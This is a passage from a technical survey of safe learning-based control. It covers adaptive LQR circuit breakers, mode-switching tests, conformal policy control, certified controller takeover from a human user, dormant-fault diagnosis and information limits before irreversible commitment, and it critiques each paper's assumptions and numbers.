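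Returning permanently to the safe policy is a drastic response to one bad period. *Almost Surely √T Regret for Adaptive LQR* (2023) uses a temporary return, which the paper compares to a circuit breaker. If the state grows too large, the controller applies the known stabilising gain for a minimum time before trying the learned gain again. The minimum time prevents the switching itself from destabilising the system. The paper proves that the breaker trips only finitely often, so these interruptions hardly affect the long-run cost.

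### Switching after enough data in a mode

A circuit breaker reacts after the learned gain has begun to fail. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (Chekan, Etesami and Langbort, 2026) instead withholds the learned gain until the controller has enough data. The system moves through a sequence of modes with unknown dynamics, as when a doctor moves a patient from one treatment to another. A mode is like a context, except that the controller always knows which mode is active and has to learn only its dynamics.

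At the start of each stay in a mode, the algorithm uses the learned gain if

(n + c)^(½ − ζ) ≥ log(2·d·t/δ)

and a known stabilising gain otherwise. Here n is the number of steps spent in this mode so far, t is the number of steps in all modes together, d is the number of state variables and c is a constant. The algorithm adds noise in either case and reduces its variance in proportion to 1/(n + c)^ζ as data accumulate. The exponent ζ lies between 0 and ½, and the best regret bound has ζ = ¼. The test then becomes

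n + c ≥ [log(2·d·t/δ)]⁴.

The right-hand side grows slowly but starts high. With one mode, two state variables, δ = 0.01 and c left out, the system would run on the fallback for about 92,000 steps. Including c would shorten this period, but its printed definition is circular because c depends on a second quantity that grows with √c. No value of c satisfies both formulas unless the system's matrices are close to zero. The test therefore shows how the required amount of data grows, but an engineer couldn't yet apply it with actual numbers.

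The threshold rises with t, so a mode that the system hasn't visited for a long time can fail the test again. The test depends only on the number of steps, not on the measurements. It assumes that the added noise makes those steps informative and that the initial estimate of each mode is already close to the truth. Under these assumptions, Chekan and colleagues prove that a learned gain that passes the test stabilises its mode with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The number of stays on the fallback grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of switches.

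Stabilising every mode isn't enough, because switching quickly between stable modes can make the state grow, as in the earlier example of a context that changed during recovery. The algorithm therefore computes a minimum stay in each mode,

(ln ρ + ln χ − ln α) / (−ln(1 − η)),

rounded up to a whole step. The cost matrices of the current and the next controller determine ρ and χ, which measure how unevenly each controller weights different directions of the state. The factor 1 − η is the shrinkage per step, and α is the shrinkage that the designer demands between switches. (This η is unrelated to the probing signal.) With ρ = χ = 2, η = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the system has to stay for ten steps. When the model is uncertain, the algorithm errs towards longer stays, which adds to the regret.

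The regret, relative to a controller that knows all the dynamics, is of order

M^(1/4)·S^(3/4) + S_m

up to logarithmic factors, for M modes and S switches. S_m counts the "malignant" switches. A switch is benign if, from every state, the best achievable cost in the old mode is at least as high as in the new one, and malignant otherwise. This last term limits the result more than it may seem to. If a system alternates between two modes with different costs, a benign switch one way makes the return malignant. At least half of the switches are then malignant, and the bound grows in proportion to S. It no longer shows that the average loss per switch disappears with learning.

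### Calibrating a new policy on data from the safe one

All the methods so far assume a model of the dynamics. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) needs only a safe policy that acts partly at random, a new policy optimised for performance, and records of how the safe policy fared. In each round the agent observes a situation x, such as a user's question, picks an action a, and incurs a loss between 0 and B, for example 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The designer sets the highest acceptable average loss, α.

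Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that the safe policy picks action a, and π(a|x) the probability under the new policy. The new policy's average loss is the average of

[π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)]·loss

over data from the safe policy. An action that the new policy would take eight times as often counts eight times as much. This works because the agent knows both sets of probabilities exactly, even though it doesn't know how the world will respond.

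To interpolate between the two policies, the method caps the ratio at a number β:

π_β(a|x) is proportional to min(π(a|x), β·π₀(a|x)).

A very small β gives the safe policy and a very large β gives the new policy. To choose β, the method starts from the smallest value and moves up, stopping as soon as the weighted loss exceeds α. Estimating the risk for many values and then picking the largest β that looks safe would repeat the mistake of the braking example, because the search would favour estimates that are too low by chance. The method also adds one imaginary observation, with the maximum loss B and the largest possible weight, to allow for the next action.

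In an invented example, the safe policy takes bold actions 10% of the time and the new policy takes them 80% of the time. The records contain 900 cautious actions with no violations and 100 bold actions with ten violations.

| β | Share of bold actions | Weighted loss, including the imaginary observation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 33% | 3.7% |
| 1.68 | 46% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.5% |
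| 8 | 80% | 8.7% |

With a tolerance of 5%, the method gives β = 1.68. The agent can sample from the capped policy by drawing actions from the new policy, accepting each with probability min(1, β·π₀/π), until it accepts one. The designer can therefore change the tolerance without retraining either policy.

The theorem requires that the safe policy's average loss be at most α, that each policy give some probability to every action the other might take, and that the situations keep coming from the same distribution. The average loss is then at most

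α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where ε measures how much β can change, in relative terms, when one observation is replaced. If α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9%. The exact weights are too expensive to compute over many rounds, so Prinster and colleagues approximate them, and the theorem doesn't strictly cover the procedure they ran.

Their main experiments were as follows:

- A filter removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers to medical questions. It kept the share of false claims among those retained at or below the target at every level tested, and kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This tested the calibration method on a filter threshold, without a safe policy.
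- A learning program chose which records to add to its training data, on three datasets that included robot arm kinematics. The share of forbidden records stayed at the target of 20%. On some datasets the final model was even more accurate than without the limit.
- A small language model proposed symbol sequences in a synthetic stand-in for protein design. Without control, over 80% of the proposals were soon infeasible. Tolerances somewhat above 60% gave slightly better results than no control, apparently because the program wasted fewer evaluations.

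A tolerance of 60% makes sense when a failure wastes one evaluation, but not when it destroys a machine. None of the three experiments controlled a physical system. On a moving machine, each action changes the next state, so a new policy would also change which situations arise, and the method assumes that it doesn't. Treating a whole run as a single action avoids this problem, but the probability ratios then multiply across steps. A ratio of 1.1 per step becomes almost 14,000 after 100 steps, and a few runs would dominate the average. The method suits decisions that the controller makes once per run, such as the choice of a gain.

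If all the records come from the machine in its present, hidden context, the method's bound on the average loss applies to that context without anyone having to identify it. If the records mix several contexts, the bound covers only the mixture. The method can't be used to justify actions that the safe policy never tries. If the safe policy is a fixed feedback rule, only an added random probe can supply the variety of actions that the calibration needs.

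### Taking over from a user

A person can also serve as the safe policy. In *Safe Autonomous Takeover for Unknown Descriptor Systems* (Wooding, Kazma and colleagues, 2026), a user operates the system safely while an algorithm looks for a controller it can certify and signals when it has found one. An existing controller can take the user's place during the search, which matters for unstable machines that are too fast for a person to control.

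The method deals with systems in which some equations hold at every instant, such as Kirchhoff's laws in an electrical network. Solving these equations for some of the variables leaves ordinary dynamics for the others:

z(k+1) = A·D(z(k)) + B·u(k)

The matrices A and B are unknown. D(z) is a known list of functions called the dictionary. For a pendulum it contains the angle, the angular velocity and the sine of the angle. After every step under the user's control, the algorithm does the following:

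1. Add the latest state and command to the record.
2. Check that the recorded values of the dictionary functions vary in every direction. If they don't, wait for more data.
3. Fit the user's commands by least squares as a weighted sum of the dictionary functions. This sum is the candidate controller.
4. Search for a barrier function V(z) = zᵀPz that never increases under the candidate controller from any state in a chosen starting region.
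5. Check that V is smaller everywhere in the starting region than anywhere in the unsafe region. If so, signal that the controller can take over.

The third step explains why the method needs so little data. Under a fixed feedback rule, the sum a + bK from the first section is enough to predict the next state. Wooding and colleagues use this fact to certify a smoothed version of the user's behaviour without identifying A and B. The resulting controller need not be more aggressive than the user. A variant of the method has more freedom because it searches for a different controller.

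In simulation, the algorithm signalled a takeover after 10 steps for a predator-prey model and after 40 steps, or 0.8 seconds, for a pendulum. The pendulum data varied enough to fit a model after 10 steps, but such data don't always suffice for a safety certificate, and the search for a barrier function to provide one kept failing until step 40.

However, the certificate does not guarantee safety for all time, because the fourth step checks only the starting region. A system can leave that region while V is still below its unsafe level, and nothing then prevents V from rising. For example, the pendulum's starting region extends to 0.3 radians, but beyond about 0.35 radians the printed controller pushes the pendulum away from the upright position. The check would have to cover every state that the system can reach.

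The printed numbers also fail the check inside the region. For a pendulum at rest at 0.1 radians, the printed controller raises the printed V by about 70% in one step. In the predator-prey example, V rises from one corner of the starting region. A misprint could explain this, but as printed, the two examples don't confirm the guarantee.

The model has no noise term either, so the fit reproduces the closed loop exactly only if the measurements are exact and nothing disturbs the system. Unnecessary functions in the dictionary only increase the data and computation required. If a necessary function is missing, the certificate no longer applies to the real system, a limitation stated in the paper.

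### When the certificate is wrong

The methods certify different things, and they differ just as much in what happens after an error.

| Method | What it certifies | If the certificate is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One-run margin | One run, with risk at most δ | The vehicle hits the wall |
| Lower-confidence rule | All runs together, with risk at most δ | The vehicle hits the wall |
| Chekan and colleagues | A stabilising gain, and a limit on the average squared size of the state from one switch to the next | The learned gain stays in use, because the test only counts steps |
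| Prinster and colleagues | The average loss of the next action | The loss enters the records and tends to lower the next β |
| Wooding and colleagues | Every future step, with no allowance for error | The user has handed over, and the algorithm provides no way back |

A limit on an average is the weakest of these guarantees for a machine that can't survive a single failure. The certificate covers every future step, but it requires an exact model, and a small model error can void it. The lower-confidence rule needs weaker assumptions, though its risk limit also fails if the assumed noise level is too low.

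Several of these methods would be safer if the old policy remained on standby. A monitor like the one in the Simplex scheme could return control to the user or the fallback gain before the system left the recoverable set. The circuit breaker in LQR does this in a simple way, but it checks only the size of the state, and a system can violate a hard limit while its state is still fairly small.

No monitor would help the braking vehicle. It already brakes as hard as it can, so if it enters too fast, switching to the safe policy can't slow it any faster. The entry speed is a commitment, an action the controller can't undo if it has wrongly ruled out a context, so all the evidence for it has to come from earlier runs.

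## What safe experiments cannot reveal

A robot arm can lose most of the strength in one joint without anyone noticing, as long as its current job doesn't use that joint. Recordings of the job contain no information about the fault, so no analysis of them will find it. A probing signal that moves the joint can reveal the fault. In some systems, however, every probe uses up some of the safety margin, and the margin runs out before the evidence is strong enough to act on.

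### Faults that leave no trace

Dormant faults, introduced in the section on safe policies, leave the distribution of the recorded data unchanged. Nguyen and Huynh require this to hold from the moment of the fault until the machine gets a new task. For example, if an actuator with effectiveness g turns a command a into g·a, a change in g stays dormant under a policy that always sends the actuator zero, because g·0 is zero for every g. More generally, a fault is dormant if the policy never reaches a combination of state and command in which the damaged machine would behave differently from the healthy one. A recording of any length then provides exactly zero nats of expected evidence about the fault.

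Many theoretical guarantees assume this can't happen. The regret bound in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) relies on a backup policy whose commands follow a Gaussian distribution, so every command has some chance of occurring. The bound contains the factor exp(D²/(2s²)), where D measures the range of the commands and s is the policy's standard deviation. For D = 1, this factor is 7.4 if s is 0.5, but about 5 × 10²¹ if s is 0.1. If the policy never varies an actuator's command, the bound is infinite.

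### Diagnostic pulses and the decision to deploy

Nguyen and Huynh's method looks for dormant faults before the machine's next task is known. It has a limited number of test runs and proceeds as follows:

1. Send a short pulse to one actuator and record the response.
2. Subtract the response predicted for a healthy machine. Call the remainder r, and let h be the remainder that a known fault in this actuator would produce. The score is r·h/‖h‖, which is large if the response deviates in the direction a fault would push it.
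3. Sort the score into one of five categories, and update the probability of a fault in each actuator by Bayes' rule. Calibration runs show how often each category occurs with and without a fault.
4. If the category is more likely with a fault than without one, use the exact score to estimate the actuator's effectiveness as well.
5. Choose the next pulse by how much it should reduce the expected loss on future tasks, relative to its cost. After an alarm, make up to two more runs to refine the estimate.

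The controller then compensates by multiplying the actuator's commands by E[g]/E[g²], where g is the actuator's effectiveness. If g is known to be 0.5, this factor is 2. If g is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1, the factor is 1.2, which avoids a large overcorrection if the actuator is healthy.

For each possible task, the method predicts the return of the compensated policy, with a mean μ and a standard deviation s. It computes the lower bound

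L = μ − s·√((1 − α)/α)

and deploys the policy if L reaches a required value. Otherwise it abstains and uses a fallback. With α = 0.1, the mean has to exceed the requirement by three standard deviations. In the experiments, a perfect return was 1 and the requirement was 0.85. A prediction of 0.94 with a standard deviation of 0.02 would therefore pass, but with a standard deviation of 0.04 it would fail. If the mean and standard deviation are right, the true return falls below L with probability at most α, whatever the shape of the distribution.

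### How many faults the pulses found

The main benchmark used six simulated robots. Each robot's current behaviour moved only one actuator. In 80% of trials, one of the unused actuators dropped to 35% of its strength at a random moment. The controller could send one pulse every five rounds until the next task, which was to reproduce a healthy robot's movement with one of the unused actuators. The table compares the method's detection rate with the highest rate among seven other ways of choosing pulses.

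| Robot | Unused actuators | Faults detected | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% |

Detection gets harder as the number of unused actuators grows, because each pulse tests only one of them. The method also finds more faults when it has more time before the new task. In a separate test on four of the robots, it found 20% of the faults with two opportunities to send a pulse, 48% with four and 69% with six.

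The method had the highest return on four of the six robots, but return is a poor measure of whether a controller has found the fault. On Humanoid, one of the alternatives detected no faults and still matched the highest return. The return is an average over 16 possible tasks that each need a different actuator, so a single fault spoils only one of them. The average can therefore stay high even if the spoiled task is a critical one, such as the emergency stop.

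The lower bounds were also less reliable than intended. With α = 0.1, the actual return should fall below the bound at most 10% of the time. It did so 15% of the time on four of the robots, and 27% of the time on two simulated walking machines whose faults were of a severity absent from the calibration runs. On those two machines, the method abstained in 64% of cases. Without the check in step 4, it abstained in only 15%, and the return fell below the bound more often, 29% of the time.

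Mild faults were hard to identify because their effect on the response is close to the noise. In a battery model, saturation distorted the relation between the score and the effectiveness, and the method became more confident in a wrong estimate. On a simulated power grid, compensating for a severe fault sometimes required a generator to change its output faster than it physically could, so a correct diagnosis did not restore the lost capability.

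Nguyen and Huynh do not require the pulses to be safe, and leave diagnostics with explicit safety constraints to future work. Their simulated robots also started every test from a saved state, which a real robot can't do. Before using such pulses with a safe policy, a designer has to check that each pulse is safe with a healthy actuator and under each fault that hasn't been ruled out.

### Evidence has to arrive before commitment

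That check may reject every pulse strong enough to be useful. Saligrama analyses how much a controller can learn before it takes an action it can't undo.

Suppose a device is either healthy or worn. We would like to run it as a healthy device, but can't yet rule out wear. A command is viable in the worn context if some sequence of later commands would still keep a worn device within its limits. Commitment is the first command that isn't viable in the worn context. The accident may come later, as with the braking vehicle in the previous section.

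The controller chooses the committing command from the data it has so far. The response to that command may show beyond doubt that the device is worn, but by then nothing can prevent the accident. Saligrama therefore ends the record just before that response arrives, and defines precommitment information as the largest KL divergence between the contexts that any uniformly safe controller can collect in such a record.

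To commit reliably on a healthy device while committing on a worn one with probability at most η_T, the controller needs about log(1/η_T) nats of information, as in the first section. Saligrama usually sets η_T to 1/T² for a run of T steps, so the controller needs about 2·log T nats.

### A device that overheats

In the heating example from the section on safe policies, each command u uses up θ·u² of a device's thermal headroom. Suppose that after each command, a sensor gives the reading

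y(t) = θ·u(t) + noise.

Let θ be 0 for a healthy device and 1 for a worn one. The initial headroom d₀ is 2, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 1, and commands range from 0 to 1. The reward at each step equals the command, so an oracle given θ = 0 runs the device at full output and earns 1,000 over 1,000 steps.

A command u also provides θ²·u²/(2σ²) nats of evidence. The ratio of evidence to headroom is θ/(2σ²) for a command of any size, so a controller that has to remain safe on a worn device can collect at most

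θ·d₀/(2σ²) = 1 nat

before commitment. At T = 1,000 it needs 13.8.

Smaller commands don't help, because two commands at full output and 200 at a tenth of full output use the same headroom and yield the same one nat of evidence. Running the device at full output for 28 steps would give enough evidence, but a worn device would overheat on the third step.

A more precise sensor or more initial headroom would raise the cap. With σ = 0.27 or d₀ = 27.6, the controller could just about collect 13.8 nats. But longer runs require more information without raising the cap. A run of a million steps needs 27.6 nats, so the same device would fall short.

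### The regret that no safe controller can avoid

Saligrama turns this shortage of evidence into a lower bound on regret. In its simplest form, every uniformly safe controller satisfies

regret ≥ G·(½·e^(−I) − α) − ζ

when the device is healthy. The terms are as follows:

- G is the reward that a healthy device can earn only if the controller commits. Without commitment, the best plan spreads the worn device's headroom evenly over the run and earns √(T·d₀/θ), or about 45. The oracle earns 1,000, so G is about 955.
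- I is the precommitment information, which is 1 nat.
- α is the largest probability with which a safe controller can commit on a worn device. Commitment overheats a worn device, so α is at most η_T, or one in a million.
- ζ allows for the rare runs in which the controller breaks a limit of the healthy device and might earn more by doing so. It is at most T·η_T, or 0.001.

The bound comes to about 176. The proof has four steps:

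1. Compare the records that a healthy and a worn device produce before commitment. The controller's own choices cancel out of the likelihood ratio, so the KL divergence is the sum of the evidence from the individual readings. By definition, it can't exceed I.
2. The record determines whether the controller commits. By the Bretagnolle-Huber inequality from the first section, the probability of not committing on a healthy device and the probability of committing on a worn one therefore add up to at least ½·e^(−I).
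3. Uniform safety keeps the probability of committing on a worn device at or below α. The probability of not committing on a healthy device is then at least ½·e^(−I) − α.
4. A run without commitment forfeits at least G. Multiplying G by this probability and subtracting ζ gives the bound.

The Bretagnolle-Huber inequality makes the proof short but loses a lot of precision. Saligrama's exact theorem replaces ½·e^(−I) − α with the smallest probability p for which

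p·log(p/(1 − α)) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/α) ≤ I.

For this device, p is about 0.905. A safe controller can therefore commit in at most 9.5% of runs on a healthy device, and its regret is at least 864 out of a possible 1,000. G grows in proportion to T while I stays at 1 nat, so the regret also grows in proportion to T.

The controller's task is no easier if wear can take any value from zero upwards. A slightly worn device tolerates more use but is also harder to tell from a healthy one. Saligrama shows that in this case even the simple bound approaches half of the oracle's total reward in long runs.

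### The same obstacle in linear-quadratic control

The linear-quadratic controllers in the previous section, whose regret grows only as √T, can add noise for as long as they need to. Saligrama constructs a linear-quadratic problem in which they can't, because safety limits the total amount of probing.

Two actuators, with commands p and q, jointly meet a demand that switches between up and down. One of them drains a hidden margin by the square of its command, and the controller doesn't know which. A noisy sensor measures the command of the actuator that drains the margin. If p is harmless, the oracle uses it to meet the whole demand. But a controller that must stay safe in both contexts can't use p freely until it has ruled out that p drains the margin.

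Before committing, the controller can gather at most about 2d₀/σ² nats of evidence, where d₀ is the initial margin. The average regret per step therefore never falls to zero if meeting the demand is worth the control effort. Reversing a command doesn't restore the margin, because the square of a negative command is still positive. Observing the regulated state perfectly doesn't help the controller identify the context, because that state responds the same way in both contexts.

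A designer can sometimes calculate the cap on evidence before building anything. For linear systems with Gaussian sensor noise of variance σ², no process noise and a single quadratic limit on the commands, the cap is the available margin times the highest ratio of squared signal to margin used, divided by 2σ². If some combination of commands produces a signal without using any margin, there is no cap, and that combination is an ideal probe. With several limits, a semidefinite program (an optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently) gives an upper bound on the evidence. The evidence is capped if this bound stays below a fixed value for runs of every length, but it might still be capped if the bound grows without limit, because the bound can be loose.

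### What removes the obstacle

A better estimator can't help, because the missing information isn't in the data. The designer has to change the device, the sensor or the safety requirement. The table shows three changes to the overheating device, for the same error probability of one in a million.

| Change | Evidence available | Time to reach 13.8 nats |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 nat in total | Never |
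| Headroom recovers by 0.1 per step | 1 + 0.05·T nats | About 256 steps |
| Sensor reads the headroom after one full command | 0.5 nats per step | About 28 steps |
| Device cools fully between runs | 1 nat per run | About 14 runs |

Replenishment works because the controller can use the recovered headroom for more probes. If the headroom recovers by b per step, the available evidence is 1 + b·T/2, so even a slow recovery eventually provides enough evidence. At b = 0.1, a controller that probes for 256 steps and then switches to full output earns about 830 over 1,000 steps on a healthy device, while one that never switches earns about 320.

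The original sensor responds only while a command is running, but a sensor that reads the remaining headroom can detect wear afterwards, because a worn device's headroom stays lower. The controller can therefore send one full command, stop, and measure the same difference of 1 repeatedly without further risk. This works only if the errors of successive readings are independent. A constant error of 1 would look exactly like wear, unless the controller also took a reading before the first command.

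Resetting the system between runs restores the margin, but the reset must not change the context, or the evidence from earlier runs no longer applies. Letting the device cool down is fine, but replacing the worn part changes the context. The same kind of reset helps the braking vehicle.

The designer can also relax the safety requirement by allowing a limited total of violations. *Safe Linear Bandits over Unknown Polytopes* (2022) evaluates learning algorithms by adding up the amounts by which each round exceeds the limits, without letting unusually safe rounds offset unsafe ones. Allowing some violation lets the controller cross the boundary a little and observe what happens, which uniform safety forbids. This is reasonable if slight overheating only shortens the device's life, but not if it starts a fire.

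Information can also come from outside the experiment. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) describes a growing body of work in which an agent facing irreversible errors may ask a mentor a limited number of questions. Similarly, a technician can inspect the device to determine whether it is worn, without using any headroom.

### Where the bound applies

The bound applies only when contexts conflict, so that the better action in one context rules out safety in the other. If a controller can come close to the oracle's performance while remaining able to recover in every context, it never has to commit, and the obstacle doesn't arise. The bound also depends on a small α. A safety rule that limits only the total number of violations may allow frequent commitment in the wrong context, which makes the bound weak.

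Unlimited evidence doesn't guarantee success either. Ruling out different contexts may require different probes, and there may be no single safe policy that can carry out all of them. The controller may also identify the context too late to use it. An aircraft can circle while its controller tests a suspect engine, but by the time the engine passes the test, there may be too little fuel left to reach the destination. Saligrama's proof that learning succeeds covers only cases like the braking example. The case where evidence keeps growing but ever more slowly remains unresolved. A controller that can't identify the context can still benefit from a shorter list of candidates, as in the earlier simulation with eight components.

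### Records from an operator who sees more

Existing records of a person operating the system safely may not replace probing, because they can be badly misleading if the operator reacted to something the sensors didn't record. *Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) shows this with a small example.

A hidden condition is good or bad with equal probability. A bold action is always safe in the good condition, but has only a 10% chance of being safe in the bad one. The operator can see the condition. They take the bold action half the time when it is good and never when it is bad. In the records, the bold action is therefore safe every time. A controller that can't see the condition and takes the same action will be safe with probability

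0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

More records of this kind would not correct the error. The operator never took the bold action in the bad condition, so the records would look the same whether that action's chance of being safe there was 0%, 10% or 50%. Choosing the action at random would reveal the true figure, but 45% of those trials would end in a violation.

Jing and Nakahira correct the records with a mediator, a measured quantity through which the command has its whole effect on the next state. The hidden condition must not influence the mediator except through the operator's choice of command. For a car on a road of unknown slipperiness, the pressure in the brakes might qualify. For a given visible state, the probability of the next state x′ after a command u is then

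Σ_m P(m|u) · Σ_v P(x′|v, m)·P(v),

where m is the brake pressure and v runs over the commands the driver might have given. The first factor describes how the command changes the pressure. The inner sum describes how the pressure changes the car's motion, with the driver's commands in their usual proportions, so the driver's habit of braking differently on slippery roads no longer distorts the result. This works only if the pressure sometimes differs from what the driver intended, including on slippery roads. Small errors in the brakes then act as an accidental probing signal, and the records have to include some of the combinations that a careful driver would avoid.

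With corrected probabilities, the controller can test each command before using it. Let Q(x, u) be the probability, given the time left, of finishing the run without a violation if the controller applies command u in state x and then follows a reference policy. The controller may use u only if Q(x, u) is at least the average of Q over the commands the reference policy would choose. At least one command always passes, because the best command can't be worse than the average. Under this rule, the probability of a safe finish never falls on average from one step to the next. So if the reference policy has at least an 80% chance of a safe finish at the start, the controller does too.

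The test does not provide uniform safety, because Q averages over the hidden condition. It also assumes that past data add no information about the current condition once the visible state is known. A fixed context violates this assumption, since every earlier response contains information about it. The method therefore suits conditions that vary along the way, such as patches of ice, better than fixed ones, such as a worn actuator or an unknown load.

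In simulation, Jing and Nakahira used records from a driver who braked harder on slippery stretches. Their controller met its target of 80% safety over ten steps, while a standard barrier method that used the recorded probabilities without correction did not. But they gave their controller an unbiased estimate of Q instead of making it learn Q from the records, so the simulation tests the rule for choosing commands but not the harder step of correcting the data.
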